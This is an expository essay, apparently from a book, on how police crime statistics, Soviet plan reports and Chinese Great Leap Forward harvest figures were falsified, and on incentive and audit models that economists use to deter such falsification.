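Homicides are much harder to hide in police records. There is a body, and a medical examiner outside the police department keeps a separate record of how the person died. Relatives, doctors and reporters may also know about the death. A robbery may leave no evidence except the victim's word, and police can record an assault as several grades less serious than it was without anyone outside the force noticing. To downgrade a murder, they would have to pass it off as an accident, a suicide or a natural death.

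Even homicide counts can differ for innocent reasons. Washington's police counted 126 homicides for 2025, while the FBI's database recorded 116. The inspector general considered both figures correct, because the police and the FBI use different rules about definitions, dates and which agencies' cases to include.

### Thefts just under the line

Theft figures often depend on a value threshold. In New York, stealing property worth more than $1,000 was grand larceny, a felony, and stealing anything less was a misdemeanour. If a thief takes a suitcase containing two business suits bought two years ago, someone has to decide what the suits are worth now. The victim may want a high valuation for the insurance claim, while a precinct commander would prefer a low one.

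Police in Washington exploited such a threshold in the early 1970s. The FBI's index of serious crime then included only thefts of property worth more than $50. David Seidman and Michael Couzens showed in 1974 that the department had been undervaluing stolen goods, which made a crackdown on crime look successful. Smith and Purtell report that the FBI responded by counting all thefts, whatever their value. This removed the national index as a reason to undervalue goods, without anyone having to catch the officers who did it. New York kept the $1,000 threshold in its internal figures.

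### CompStat in New York

New York's police department introduced CompStat, short for "compare statistics", in 1994. Analysts map recent crimes, and senior officers question precinct commanders about them at regular meetings. The meetings focus on the serious offences in the FBI's index. Many other departments copied the system. The New York police reported that index crime had fallen by almost 80 per cent since 1990.

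Some officers said part of the reported fall in crime was false. One officer, Adrian Schoolcraft, secretly recorded supervisors telling whole shifts, against department rules, not to take a robbery report unless the victim would come to the station. An internal investigation later confirmed his allegations.

Eterno, Verma and Silverman emailed an anonymous survey to 4,069 retired New York officers in 2012 to find out how common such practices were (*Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, 2014). Nearly half replied, and the analysis covers 1,770 of them. Respondents rated pressure from management on a scale from 1 to 10.

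| | Retired 1981–1993 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of at least one report changed to improve the figures | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Pressure to reduce index crime | 4.46 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Pressure to downgrade index crimes | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Pressure to report crime accurately | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |

The practice evidently predates CompStat, since almost a third of the officers who retired before CompStat began knew of altered reports. In CompStat's early years, officers felt more pressure to reduce crime and slightly more pressure to report it accurately. Later the pressure to reduce crime kept rising, but the pressure for accuracy fell back. Eterno and colleagues suggest that further reductions became harder to achieve after the large falls of the 1990s. The squad model predicts more falsification when target tension rises in this way.

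The survey can't show how many crimes the police misrecorded, because knowing of one altered report counted the same as knowing of four, and the knowledge could be second-hand. The comparison between the last two groups is also flawed, because everyone who retired from 1994 onwards was asked to describe only what had happened since 1994. The middle group therefore had at most eight years to come across an altered report, while many in the last group had far longer. This could account for much of the jump from 34.5 to 55.5 per cent. It explains the gap between the first and last groups less well, because the first group could draw on their whole careers, although they had also had longer to forget.

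Eterno and colleagues found that officers who rated the pressure to downgrade crimes one point higher had 36 per cent higher odds of knowing about altered reports, after allowing for other factors. Rank, race, sex and education made no significant difference. But the link with pressure is partly circular, because anyone who had seen colleagues downgrade crimes would probably report pressure to do so.

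In January 2011 Commissioner Raymond Kelly appointed three former federal prosecutors to review how the department audited its crime figures. According to Morganteen (2013), he did so under growing pressure from Eterno and Silverman's earlier research and press coverage of Schoolcraft's tapes. The reviewers examined the department's audits from 2009 to 2011. They called the audit programme "robust" and "professional", as DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013) reports, but found that some precincts kept making "egregious" errors even though supervisors had checked the reports. They suggested that supervisors might not be reviewing the reports properly or, at worst, might be complicit in the downgrading. Eterno and colleagues point out that the reviewers examined the auditing system and not the written crime reports, so they weren't well placed to determine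 which explanation was right. The reviewers recommended formal outside review of the audits and more accountability for those responsible for the worst errors.

### How much of the fall was real

Some evidence supporting the New York figures comes from outside the police. Interviewers for the National Crime Victimization Survey ask a sample of households about crimes they have suffered, whether or not they reported them. In a 2003 paper that Smith and Purtell summarize, Patrick Langan and Matthew Durose found that trends in the survey and in New York's police figures matched closely, and more closely after CompStat began. The police homicide count also agreed well with the medical examiner's.

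Eterno and colleagues reply that victims rarely know how the police classified their reports. That matters if a researcher relies on victims to confirm that the police recorded crimes correctly, but it doesn't affect what victims tell interviewers about the crimes themselves. A better objection is that the paper dates from 2003, and the survey of retired officers suggests that the problem was worst in the following decade.

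Smith and Purtell compared New York's controls with those of eight other large departments and judged New York's the most robust. Their evidence was weaker than that conclusion suggests, because they relied on written procedures and conversations with senior officers and did not watch an audit or test the samples. The New York City Police Foundation paid for the study, though Smith and Purtell state that police officials did not try to influence its conclusions.

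Hospital figures fit the police figures less well. Emergency visits for assault in New York rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline. Visits for firearm assaults rose from 224 to 514. Eterno and colleagues rightly treat this as a serious warning sign, but 224 visits in a year looks very low for a city of eight million people, so better recording by hospitals may explain some of the increase.

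Both sides could be largely right, because when crime has fallen a long way, even a good deal of falsification barely changes the size of the reported fall. If the true number of serious crimes in a city fell from 100,000 a year to 25,000 and the police hid a fifth of those 25,000, they would publish 20,000, and the reported fall would be 80 per cent instead of 75.

The effect on a single year is much larger. If the true number then stayed at 25,000 and the police hid 24 per cent, they would publish 19,000, and a year without progress would look like a 5 per cent improvement. Commanders at CompStat meetings have to answer for recent changes, so they gain most from this kind of falsification, which matters least to a historian of the 1990s. If the true number stayed flat, they would have to hide a larger share every year to keep the published figures falling.

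### Where an audit starts

Auditors can test classification by reading an officer's account of an incident and checking whether the offence fits. The Chicago Office of Inspector General (2023) did this with a sample of assault-related reports and found that police had misclassified 3.1 per cent of them. It didn't check whether the accounts were true, so its audit would miss cases where an officer left a weapon out of his account or never wrote an account at all.

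An audit that starts with the victim's call can find crimes that never reached the records. The Northumbria Police and Crime Commissioner's *Audit of Crime Recording Standards* (2014) explains that the Home Office Counting Rules define which offences police in England and Wales must report to the government. In 2014 the national police inspectorate checked whether forces had recorded a crime where the rules required one, using a sample of reports from the public, and estimated that about a fifth of reported crimes were missing. Earlier that year the UK Statistics Authority had withdrawn the "National Statistics" label, a mark of official quality, from the police figures. Later inspections found much better recording, with more than nine in ten reported crimes entering the records.

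The English figure isn't directly comparable with Chicago's, because the auditors in the two places looked for different faults. A missing record also doesn't prove falsification, since an overworked officer may have forgotten to file the report rather than chosen not to.

### Washington, D.C.

Washington's case is harder to judge because the figures became part of a national political fight. In August 2025 President Trump took temporary control of the city's police, claiming that crime was rising and that officials had manipulated the statistics. Republicans on the House Oversight Committee then interviewed eight current and former district commanders.

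The department's daily crime report covers only nine serious offences. *Leadership Breakdown* (14 December 2025), a report by the House Oversight Committee's majority staff, accuses the police chief, Pamela Smith, of pressing commanders to move crimes into categories outside that list. One commander said he had reported a shooting in which nobody was hit as an assault with a dangerous weapon, but an executive assistant chief decided it was "endangerment with a firearm", a newer offence that the daily report leaves out. Another had noticed cases in which residents came home to find the door open and the television gone, and officers recorded an unlawful entry and a theft instead of a burglary. Unlawful entry isn't on the list either.

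Commanders also described humiliating briefings. One said Smith reacted worse to increases in the published offences than to increases in the others. Several believed they could lose their posts over bad figures.

Democratic staff on the House Oversight Committee replied five days later with *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), which quotes the same interviews. One commander denied even indirect pressure to use the newer offences more often. Another had not experienced pressure to change classifications, and thought that most cases of endangerment with a firearm would previously have been recorded as unlawful discharge, a less serious offence, so the new category had made the records harsher. Commanders also had a reason to want accurate figures. The department used them to decide where to send officers, so a commander who hid crimes could lose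 the staff needed to deal with them.

The Democratic staff's claim that commanders "consistently" denied pressure to downgrade crimes doesn't fit the testimony that the majority had already published. But the majority relied heavily on two of the eight commanders for its account of how downgrading worked. The committee hadn't released the full transcripts when the Democrats replied, so outsiders couldn't check either side's choice of testimony. Conditions may also have varied between districts.

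AP reported that a separate investigation by the US Attorney, Jeanine Pirro, found a significant number of reports misclassified in ways that made crime look lower, but no grounds for criminal charges. The Democratic staff cite a leaked draft, which lists ten aggravated assaults that should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon. It also lists six misclassified cases of endangerment with a firearm, but none of those belonged in that category. These small numbers weaken the majority's claims about gun offences and assaults, but they are little help in judging theft, where the strongest evidence later emerged.

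That evidence came from a 554-page report by the department's own internal affairs investigators. According to The Washington Times (2026), the report linked 19 officers to misconduct over the data, and 13 faced possible dismissal. Captain George Donigian had downgraded 360 thefts to "taking property without right", a category that doesn't appear in the daily report. He admitted mislabelling crimes and blamed extreme pressure from his superiors. Michael Pulliam, a former district commander, had reclassified 157 offences and said he did so to make the records more accurate.

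NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting* notes that the investigators did not find that Smith had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. Smith, who resigned in December 2025, has repeatedly denied manipulating the statistics. The department put 13 officers on leave in May 2026. By late July, two had left the department and the other 11 were still on leave, facing long disciplinary proceedings.

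The city's inspector general reported on 28 July 2026. To avoid repeating the other inquiries, his office examined the department's controls and did not test whether past figures were accurate. It found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of those controls between 2015 and 2025. Until about 2013, a Staff Review Unit outside the patrol hierarchy had compared officers' accounts with the offence classifications they chose, and could send reports back for correction. While changing its computer system, the department disbanded the unit and never replaced it, though rules assigning the unit duties remained in force.

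After that, the job of catching errors fell to district commanders and their supervisors, who had to answer for the figures. Authorised users could change the offence in an approved report without a second approval or an automatic notice to the officer who wrote it. The software logged these changes, but nobody routinely read the logs. Some of the people inspectors interviewed described supervisors influencing classifications to match the crime trends they wanted. The inspector general didn't establish who intended to falsify anything, and weak controls would have let honest mistakes through as easily as false entries.

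Most likely, crime fell substantially and some officers exaggerated the fall. Every commander the committee interviewed said that crime had fallen since 2023, and recorded homicides had dropped each year. The Democratic staff also cite the FBI's figures, which are a poor check because they come largely from the same police reports. The emergency room visits and gunshot sensor data they cite are better checks because officers don't control them.

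### Telling error from falsification

The direction of the mistakes can help auditors tell deliberate misclassification from honest error. Suppose an audit of 1,000 reports finds 30 wrong. If 15 are too lenient and 15 too harsh, the published total may be about right, but if 27 are too lenient and 3 too harsh, something is pushing the figures down. The cause could still be an honest misunderstanding, such as the belief that a scratch from a telephone can't be a felony, so auditors also need to know which offences officers confuse. Poorly trained officers should confuse two published offences about as often as they confuse a published offence with a similar unpublished one. If nearly all the mistakes take crimes off the published list, poor training is a much less likely explanation.

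Auditors can also look at what happens when incentives change. In mid-May 2026, after the scandal had become public and Smith had left, Washington's police data showed killings down 36 per cent on the year and robberies down 26 per cent, but assaults with a dangerous weapon up 37 per cent. This resembles Chicago under Orlando Wilson, where recorded thefts jumped while homicides barely changed. Officers in Washington may have stopped recording these assaults as lesser offences, in which case the lesser offences should have fallen by a similar number. If they didn't, the increase in assaults could be real.

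A count of changes is not enough to judge an individual officer. An honest commander may lower many classifications because detectives find new video or witnesses change their stories. Investigators therefore need to review the files behind both Pulliam's 157 changes and Donigian's 360. The system's logs show who edited a report and when. An edit that follows new evidence is probably routine, but one that follows a call from headquarters, with no new evidence in the file, is suspicious. A written instruction or an admission like Donigian's is even stronger evidence.

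Reviewers who don't know the original classification or the district could classify a sample of reports again. They would still depend on the officers' accounts, so someone would also have to ring a sample of victims and ask what happened.

Finding crimes that have no report requires another source, such as records of emergency calls. The inspector general recommended comparing these calls with crime reports. The police accepted his other proposals but not this one, arguing that call operators have no training in the criminal code and that an officer at the scene will often reach a different conclusion from the operator. The inspector general agreed that such differences aren't errors in themselves, but asked the department to reconsider because the comparison could reveal incidents that had never become crime reports.

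## False output reports in the Soviet Union and Maoist China

Inventing factory output is harder to hide than leaving a robbery out of police figures, because a customer is waiting for the goods. The robbery victim is often the only outsider who could notice the omission, and victims rarely check crime statistics. In *pripiski (plan fraud)*, the economist Harrison (2016) gives the example of a Soviet enterprise that must produce 100 tons of steel, delivers 70 and reports 100. The state purchaser is 30 tons short, and so are the factories that were going to use the steel. The manager has falsified the report, the last step in the measuring chain, and he needs the people who went short to keep quiet.

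*Pripiski*, Russian for "add-ons", were the fictional goods in such a report. Campbell's nail factories at least made real nails.

### What the archives contain

Scholars used to study pripiski through censored newspapers and interviews with emigrants. Harrison's *Forging Success* (2010) instead uses the records of Soviet courts and Communist Party investigators. Its first set of cases comes from a crackdown that followed a secret decree in July 1946, which condemned prosecutors and courts for treating pripiski too leniently. The courts held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947, and local justice ministries sent Moscow short summaries of 59 of them.

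The second set comes from the party. Most managers were members, and the party had to expel a member before a court could try him. The party's control commission investigated 101 complaints of plan fraud between 1943 and 1962 and found 88 of them justified.

Where the records give a figure, the average fraud was 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party investigations. These averages cover only 10 trials and 29 investigations. Officials may also have picked out the more serious cases, so the typical fraud was probably smaller. Small frauds hardly appear in the files, and Harrison infers that the authorities overlooked a great many. The files alone couldn't establish that, but interviews with emigrants support him. They had described a system in which nearly everyone exaggerated a little and few people dared to invent much.

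Managers had strong reasons to exaggerate. A factory director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of his basic salary, and in some cases up to 200 per cent. False reports bunched just above this threshold, as the squad model predicts. In the 16 party cases with a figure, the lowest claim was 100 per cent of the plan and the median was 100.9. A higher claim would have earned a larger reward but also encouraged planners to set a higher target next time.

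### Four ways to meet a plan on paper

Harrison distinguishes four types of fraud, which differ mainly in who could expose them. The table gives the number of party cases of each type. He couldn't classify another 31, and some cases involved more than one type.

| Type | What the manager did | Who could expose him | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reserves | Used machines, workers or land that the planners didn't know about | His own staff | 5 |
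| Borrowed output | Reported unfinished goods and delivered them later | His staff and the buyer | 21 |
| Simple fraud | Reported goods that were substandard or imaginary, with no intention of making up the shortfall | His staff and a buyer with little reason to protect him | 15 |
| Joint ventures | Arranged fictional or repeated sales with the buyer | Any of the partners, or consumers who went short | 23 |

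Hiding reserves was the safest way to misreport because the buyer still got his goods. A textile factory near Vladimir met its plan with hidden extra equipment, and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan overstated its yield by leaving some fields out of its reported acreage. Both reported real output but false productivity. The few cases in the files came to light because the manager was also guilty of something else, such as corruption or nepotism, and one of his staff reported him.

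A manager who expected to catch up could report that the plan had been met and finish the work the following month. In August 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, told Moscow it had met its monthly plan, but it didn't finish the work until 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44 per cent of that month's plan to complete. The provincial party secretary told the director to make up the difference by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had completed 100.3 per cent of the plan, but it didn't reach its September target until 15 October.

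In a scheme like this the buyer had to sign for goods he hadn't received. He usually did so to keep the seller's goodwill, because a seller he exposed could treat him even worse in future. The arrangement could last for a while if the seller later caught up. The tank factory was probably found out because it won third prize in a national competition and the workers, who knew it hadn't earned the prize, began to grumble.

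Other managers had no hope of catching up. In the last days of 1960, city leaders in Chelyabinsk accepted 36 blocks of flats as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof. City officials had shared a bonus of a million rubles for the previous year's plan, which they had also failed to complete properly. The residents went short, and their protests made the scandal public.

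### The potatoes of Ovruch

In a joint venture, the buyer took full part in the fraud. Almost all these schemes involved farms. In 1960 the provinces of western Ukraine had to send 607,000 tons of potatoes to the industrial east, and by 1 November they were 147,000 tons short. The Ukrainian government agreed to count potatoes that farms promised to store and deliver in the spring.

On 12 November officials in Ovruch district met the managers of the local collective farms and gave them receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes. The state procurement office paid the farms the official buying price of 340 rubles a ton, 680,000 rubles in total. If a farm failed to deliver, it would have to buy the missing potatoes back at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton.

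In the spring the farms had no potatoes to deliver, so they paid 700 rubles a ton for 2,000 tons, or 1.4 million rubles. They lost 720,000 rubles on potatoes that never left the district. But the farms had receipts for everything they had promised, and the procurement office had records of buying 2,000 tons and selling them at the usual margin, so an auditor comparing the two sets of accounts would have found that they agreed.

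In the squad model, the agent who falsifies also bears the burden of doing so. The officials in Ovruch met their plan, but the farms were left with less money to pay their workers, and people in eastern Ukraine didn't get their potatoes. The officials themselves bore much less than the total burden of the falsification.

In another kind of joint venture, officials and farm managers passed off real goods as new output. In December 1958 officials in Krasnyi Kholm, a district north-west of Moscow, were short of dairy products and told a dozen farm managers to send people to buy them in the shops of Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold the state a ton and a half of shop-bought butter as new produce. They lost money because the state paid less than the retail price. The state counted the same butter twice, and the shops had less to sell to townspeople.

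### How many people could keep a secret

Joint ventures involved more than 12 people on average, compared with five or fewer for the other types. Harrison reasoned that a manager with only one accomplice can't get buyers, subordinates and superiors to support the same story, while in a big ring somebody is likely to talk. Medium-sized rings should therefore escape detection most often, and so be rare among the frauds that investigators caught. In the trials, he counted 37 cases with 1 or 2 defendants, 6 with 3 to 5, and 5 with 6 to 12. He concluded that rings of three to five people were best at avoiding detection.

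The reasoning is plausible but the evidence is weak, because the files contain only detected frauds. If managers rarely formed rings of four, the files would contain few of them even if investigators caught rings of every size at the same rate. Prosecutors also rarely charged superiors who had known about a fraud, so a case may have fewer defendants than the ring had members. The gap is far less obvious in the party files, which cover more of these superiors and contain 39 cases with one or two people, 34 with three to five, and 14 with more than five.

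Another problem is that Harrison's counts for the trials add up to 48, although there were 59. If the missing 11 belong in the middle group, it has 17 cases and the gap disappears. His statistical test showed that the sizes don't fit a standard smooth curve, but small whole numbers can fail that test without a gap in the middle. Harrison published his coded data in *Soviet Plan Fraud*, so anyone who wants to rely on the finding can recount the cases.

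### Why superiors helped

The party secretary in Chelyabinsk supervised the tank factory, but he also answered to Moscow for its results. If he exposed the director, he would be reporting a failure in his own province. Ministries also shared the credit for a fulfilled plan. The people best placed to catch a false report therefore often gained from it, as Atlanta's senior school officials did from rising test scores.

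Employees who exposed fraud usually complained about their immediate bosses, who were much closer than the authorities in Moscow and could retaliate. The historian Nicholas Lampert, whose work Harrison summarizes, found that whistleblowers could expect few rewards and many penalties.

Even when the party established that a manager had lied, it usually did little. In four out of five party cases the worst punishment was a transfer to another post, and prosecution was considered in only about one in seven. Harrison found no connection between the punishment and the size of the fraud. One reason for this leniency was that managers often could not meet their plans without breaking some rule, so investigators struggled to tell a loyal manager from a dishonest one. Experienced managers were also hard to replace. And if the plan was impossible, accepting a false report spared the leadership from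 admitting its mistake.

The courts were much harsher during the crackdown of 1946–47. They convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted up to January 1947 and sentenced four people to death. They also punished collusion, as each additional defendant in a case was associated with about five more months on the average sentence and more than a year on the longest one, after controlling for other factors. But the campaign soon faded, and by late spring most of the republics that still sent reports had at most two cases a month. Despite the severe sentences during the crackdown, a manager deciding whether to cheat in an ordinary year faced a low expected penalty.

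### The Ryazan affair

In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted his country to match the United States in meat consumption per person by 1965. Annual meat deliveries would have to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in the rural province of Ryazan, south-east of Moscow, made ambitious promises, which Khrushchev praised in public. Other provinces then made similar promises.

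At first, reported deliveries rose very fast. Farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses. Officials counted future deliveries as already made, and counted the same meat more than once as it passed between provinces. A province could make up its shortfall by buying from its neighbours, but this failed when the neighbours were trying to do the same.

The fraud damaged the farms' finances. In October 1960 Ryazan's collective farms had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and owed 350 million, according to the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, whom Harrison quotes. On many farms people stopped going to work because there was no money to pay them. The scandal became public in January 1961. Larionov shot himself, other regional leaders were disgraced, and in May the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting. Leonid Brezhnev called the affair "a shameful business"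 in his notes for the speech that led to Khrushchev's dismissal in 1964.

Harrison argues that Ryazan's false reports may have prevented something worse, because an honest attempt to meet the target would have meant slaughtering even more animals, leaving less meat for years afterwards. That is probably right if the target couldn't be changed. But the false reports also made the target look achievable and encouraged other provinces to copy Ryazan.

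### Did everyone cheat equally?

Western economists who tried to measure Soviet growth had to decide how to treat pripiski, the padding of output reports. In 1956 Alec Nove proposed a law of "equal cheating". He accepted that managers exaggerated but saw no reason to expect them to do so more in one year than in another. Suppose output rises from 100 to 110 and managers overstate it by 5 per cent in both years. Reported output is 105 and then 115.5, so measured growth is still 10 per cent. If managers instead overstate the second year's output by 10 per cent, the reported figure for that year is 121, and growth appears to be about 15 per cent.

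Gregory Grossman and Stephen Shenfield doubted Nove's law because they expected managers to cheat more when plans were more ambitious, as the squad does in the model.

Harrison's party cases come in three waves, with peaks during the war, just before Stalin's death in 1953, and in 1960. Years with more cases also had larger frauds, which suggests that the waves don't just reflect stricter policing, since investigators who are cracking down usually start to pursue smaller offences and so bring down the average size. The commission also admitted in 1961 that it had neglected warnings about farm reports. The files average fewer than five cases a year, so this is modest evidence against Nove.

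It is less clear that target tension caused the waves, because Harrison has no measure of how demanding plans were from year to year. In his 2010 paper, he notes that the economy was growing steadily before the last wave and suggests that managers copied one another. In his 2016 entry, he says that Shenfield was "on the right track". Both explanations seem to apply to the Ryazan affair, since the target was extreme and other provinces copied the first one to promise it. Harrison thinks the waves matter little for the long-run growth rate, but they could distort the figures for individual years.

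### China's record harvest

In 1958 Mao Zedong, China's leader, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly increase farm and industrial output. Local officials competed to announce record yields, known as "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) traces how the claims grew. The first record claimed for rice, in July, was about 24 tons per hectare, and by 5 September officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450.

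The leadership didn't believe all the reports it received. In November 1958 the vice-premier in charge of agriculture told Mao that the national harvest would be 425 million tons after allowing for exaggeration, and 375 million at worst. Statisticians later recalculated it as 200 million. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) estimates that the reported national total was exaggerated by 88 per cent in 1958 and 59 per cent in 1959. The 1958 estimate would make the reported total about 375 million tons.

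All 22 provinces in Fan and colleagues' table overstated their harvests. Shandong reported 50 million tons but had harvested about 12 million. Jilin exaggerated the least, by 13 per cent.

A Soviet manager who reported goods he hadn't produced left his buyer short, so he needed the buyer to keep quiet. Chinese officials who exaggerated the harvest didn't need this, because the state collected real grain based on their false reports and the farmers went short instead. Suppose a village harvests 100 tons and needs 75 for food, seed and animals. If the state takes 80 per cent of the surplus, it takes 20 tons and the village keeps 80. If officials report a harvest of 150 tons, the surplus appears to be 75, so the state takes 60 and the village keeps only 40. The tonnages are hypothetical, but the central government did demand 80 to 90 per cent of the surplus.

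According to He and Wu, the state took 40 per cent more grain in 1959 than in 1957, although output had fallen by 13 per cent. Officials who had reported enormous harvests couldn't easily explain why they had no grain to deliver, so they accused farmers of hiding it. They searched homes, detained heads of households and withheld rations.

The false figures also distorted planning. Mao worried about what to do with so much grain and proposed planting less of it. The area sown fell by about 10 per cent in 1959, partly because millions of farm workers had moved into industry. China's net grain exports that year reached 4.16 million tons, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s. Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about 4 million people in 1959 and 10 million in 1960. Estimates for the whole famine range from 16 million to more than 30 million deaths. False reports were only one cause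 of the famine, since the collective farms and the loss of farm labour had reduced the harvest.

### Ambition and fear

Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, blamed the ambition of provincial leaders. They compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, a lower rank. Alternates had more to gain from promotion, because full members enjoyed far greater privileges and had little chance of rising further. They found that excess grain procurement was about 3 per cent higher under alternates, and the death rate about 1.1 per thousand higher.

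Those figures are no longer safe to rely on, because the American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that errors in the article may make its core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, had returned to the question by comparing leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between alternate and full members. The gap in procurement between them was three times the average gap between the two grades. This is consistent with officials close to promotion trying hardest, but Kung also co-wrote the earlier article. Both articles measure how much grain leaders took, which is only indirect evidence of how much they lied.

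He and Wu measured the lying more directly and attributed it to fear. In 1957 and 1958 the party had punished nearly half a million people as "rightists", many of them officials who had criticised its policies when Mao invited them to. Across about 1,400 counties, officials exaggerated more where the party had purged more people, and those counties also lost more grain and had more deaths. To test whether the purge was the cause, He and Wu compared counties that the Communists had captured slightly earlier or later in the civil war. Those captured later had more purge victims and higher famine mortality. The comparison would be misleading if the date of capture affected the famine in some other way. The paper is also still a draft.

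The two explanations are compatible, but they would need different remedies. An official who lied out of ambition might report honestly if his promotion didn't depend on the harvest, but one who lied out of fear would also need to know that a poor harvest wouldn't mark him as an enemy. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the false reports at a party meeting, and Mao purged him. After that, officials had good reason to think they would be punished more severely for telling the truth than for lying.

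### What the leadership knew

Historians also disagree about whether central leaders understood what was happening. Fan and colleagues tried to infer what officials knew from how they acted. The central government decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much to return to the villages. Both should have responded to the famine if they knew about it.

Provincial officials responded early to poor harvests. For every 100 tons by which a province's harvest fell below its earlier average, they returned about 15 extra tons of grain to the villages in 1959 and 11 in 1960. These officials reported large harvests to Beijing while sending grain back to people who had none, sometimes from state granaries without telling the central government. Beijing did not significantly reduce its grain demands on the worst-hit provinces until 1961. It had reduced its demands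 after floods in 1954 and 1956, which Fan and colleagues take as evidence that it would have helped sooner if it had known about the shortages.

Other economists, Meng, Qian and Yared, put more weight on rigid procurement quotas, which the state couldn't adjust quickly when harvests fell. Fan and colleagues answer that the quotas had been flexible enough in the flood years. But they also report that in 1958 the government introduced a system that fixed each province's transfers based on 1957 levels. These rules might have stopped transfers from responding to bad harvests even if Beijing had known the truth. Fan and colleagues' method also can't distinguish a government that didn't know from one that knew and chose not to act. They think Mao would not have accepted so many deaths, since peasants were the basis of his support, but their data can't test this judgement.

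A few local officials did report shortages in 1959. Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and months later they replied that the problem was under control. So the leadership had some warning of hunger, even if it didn't know the scale. The evidence that it misjudged the harvest is stronger, because it proposed planting less grain, which a government expecting a shortage would have had little reason to do.

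Beijing had few ways of checking the reports. It had closed the private grain markets, where rising prices would have revealed a shortage, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. The head of the national statistics bureau advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their local leaders, but to keep the genuine figures in case the central government asked for them. Late in 1960, after Mao heard of mass deaths in Xinyang prefecture, he asked his security guards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Early the next year Liu Shaoqi, the second most senior leader, spent two months in his home province of Hunan and learned how false the harvest figures had been. The government then cut its demands for grain and began to import it.

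## How pay and audits should be set when reports can be falsified

In 1959, China's leaders praised large harvest reports, punished officials who disputed them and had few ways to check the figures. A principal who wants accurate reports can change what he pays for them, how often he checks them and what happens to people who lie. Economists have studied these choices since the 1970s, mostly with theoretical models. Their results are a better guide to the direction of each change, and the assumptions it depends on, than to its size.

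### Cutting pay or checking more

In the earlier police squad example, if the chief pays b per point, the squad adds e = b/c real points and f = (b − pφ)/k false ones. As before, c = 2, k = 1 and the expected penalty pφ is 4, now split into a 10 per cent chance of discovery (p) and a punishment of 40 (φ). Suppose that a real point is worth 20 to the chief and a false one nothing, and that the punishment is a suspension, which brings him no money.

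A chief who thought falsification was impossible would set b at 10, expecting to pay 50 for 5 real points worth 100. But he would also get 6 false points, so he would pay 110 and lose 10.

He could pay less per point or check more records. Suppose he has already paid for the existing checks, and each percentage point he adds to p costs him 1.

| Chief's choice | b | p | Real points | False points | Pay | Extra checks | Chief's net gain |
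|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 10 | 10% | 5 | 6 | 110 | 0 | −10 |
| Cut pay only | 4.67 | 10% | 2.33 | 0.67 | 14 | 0 | 32.67 |
| Check more only | 10 | 25% | 5 | 0 | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Do both | 7.5 | 18.75% | 3.75 | 0 | 28.13 | 8.75 | 38.13 |

Checking more is slightly better than cutting pay, because it preserves the reward for detective work. Doing both is better still, since a squad with less to gain from a false point needs less checking. This depends on the price of checks. If each extra percentage point of checking cost 2, the chief should buy none and only cut the pay rate, to 4.67.

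At that rate he accepts two thirds of a false point. He could stop all falsification by paying 4, but he would then get only 2 real points and his net gain would fall to 32.

### Weaker pay and tolerated falsification

Company owners face the chief's problem when they pay managers in shares. Goldman and Slezak (2006), in *An equilibrium model of incentive contracts in the presence of information manipulation*, call such pay a "double-edged sword" because it encourages managers to work, but also to spend the company's resources on making its results look better. The second effect is a reason to use less share-based pay.

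The risk of falsified reports can also be a reason to tie a manager's pay more closely to reported results, even though this raises the reward for lying. A manager who can disguise a bad year is partly insured against its effect on his pay, so he has less reason to work hard to avoid one. Owners may need the stronger link to keep him working hard.

Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, studied contracts for sharing risk, such as one between a farmer with an uncertain harvest and a landlord who doesn't mind risk. The landlord can see the harvest, but the farmer can disguise its size at a cost. Among contracts that prevent any disguise, the best one generally has the farmer pay the same amount for all poor harvests. Above a certain harvest size, the payment rises, but by less than the value of the extra grain. If the landlord took the full value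 of the extra grain, he would remove all the farmer's risk but give him the most to gain by hiding grain. The smaller increase leaves the farmer with some risk so that he has nothing to gain by hiding grain.

However, Lacker and Weinberg found that the best contract overall may require some falsification, though never for the very best harvests. Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare (1995), in *Costly Distortion of Information in Agency Problems*, explain why this can be worthwhile. In their model, the agent has private information and can misreport it at a cost. The principal can always get honest reports, but he may have to pay the agent a great deal to give up the chance to lie.

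Suppose that police districts have a difficulty of either 1 or 2, that hard districts get a larger budget, and that a squad that exaggerates its district's difficulty by f faces trouble it would pay f²/2 to avoid. A squad in an easy district that reports a difficulty of 2 exaggerates by 1, so its trouble is equivalent to losing 0.5. To get an honest report from that squad, the chief must pay it the value of the extra budget minus 0.5.

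Now suppose the chief gives the larger budget only to squads that report 3. Squads in hard districts must exaggerate by 1, and he pays them 0.5 to compensate. A squad in an easy district would have to exaggerate by 2, which costs 2. Even after collecting the 0.5, it would gain 1 less from lying than before, so he can pay it 1 less to report honestly. He saves money as long as there are fewer than two hard districts for every easy one.

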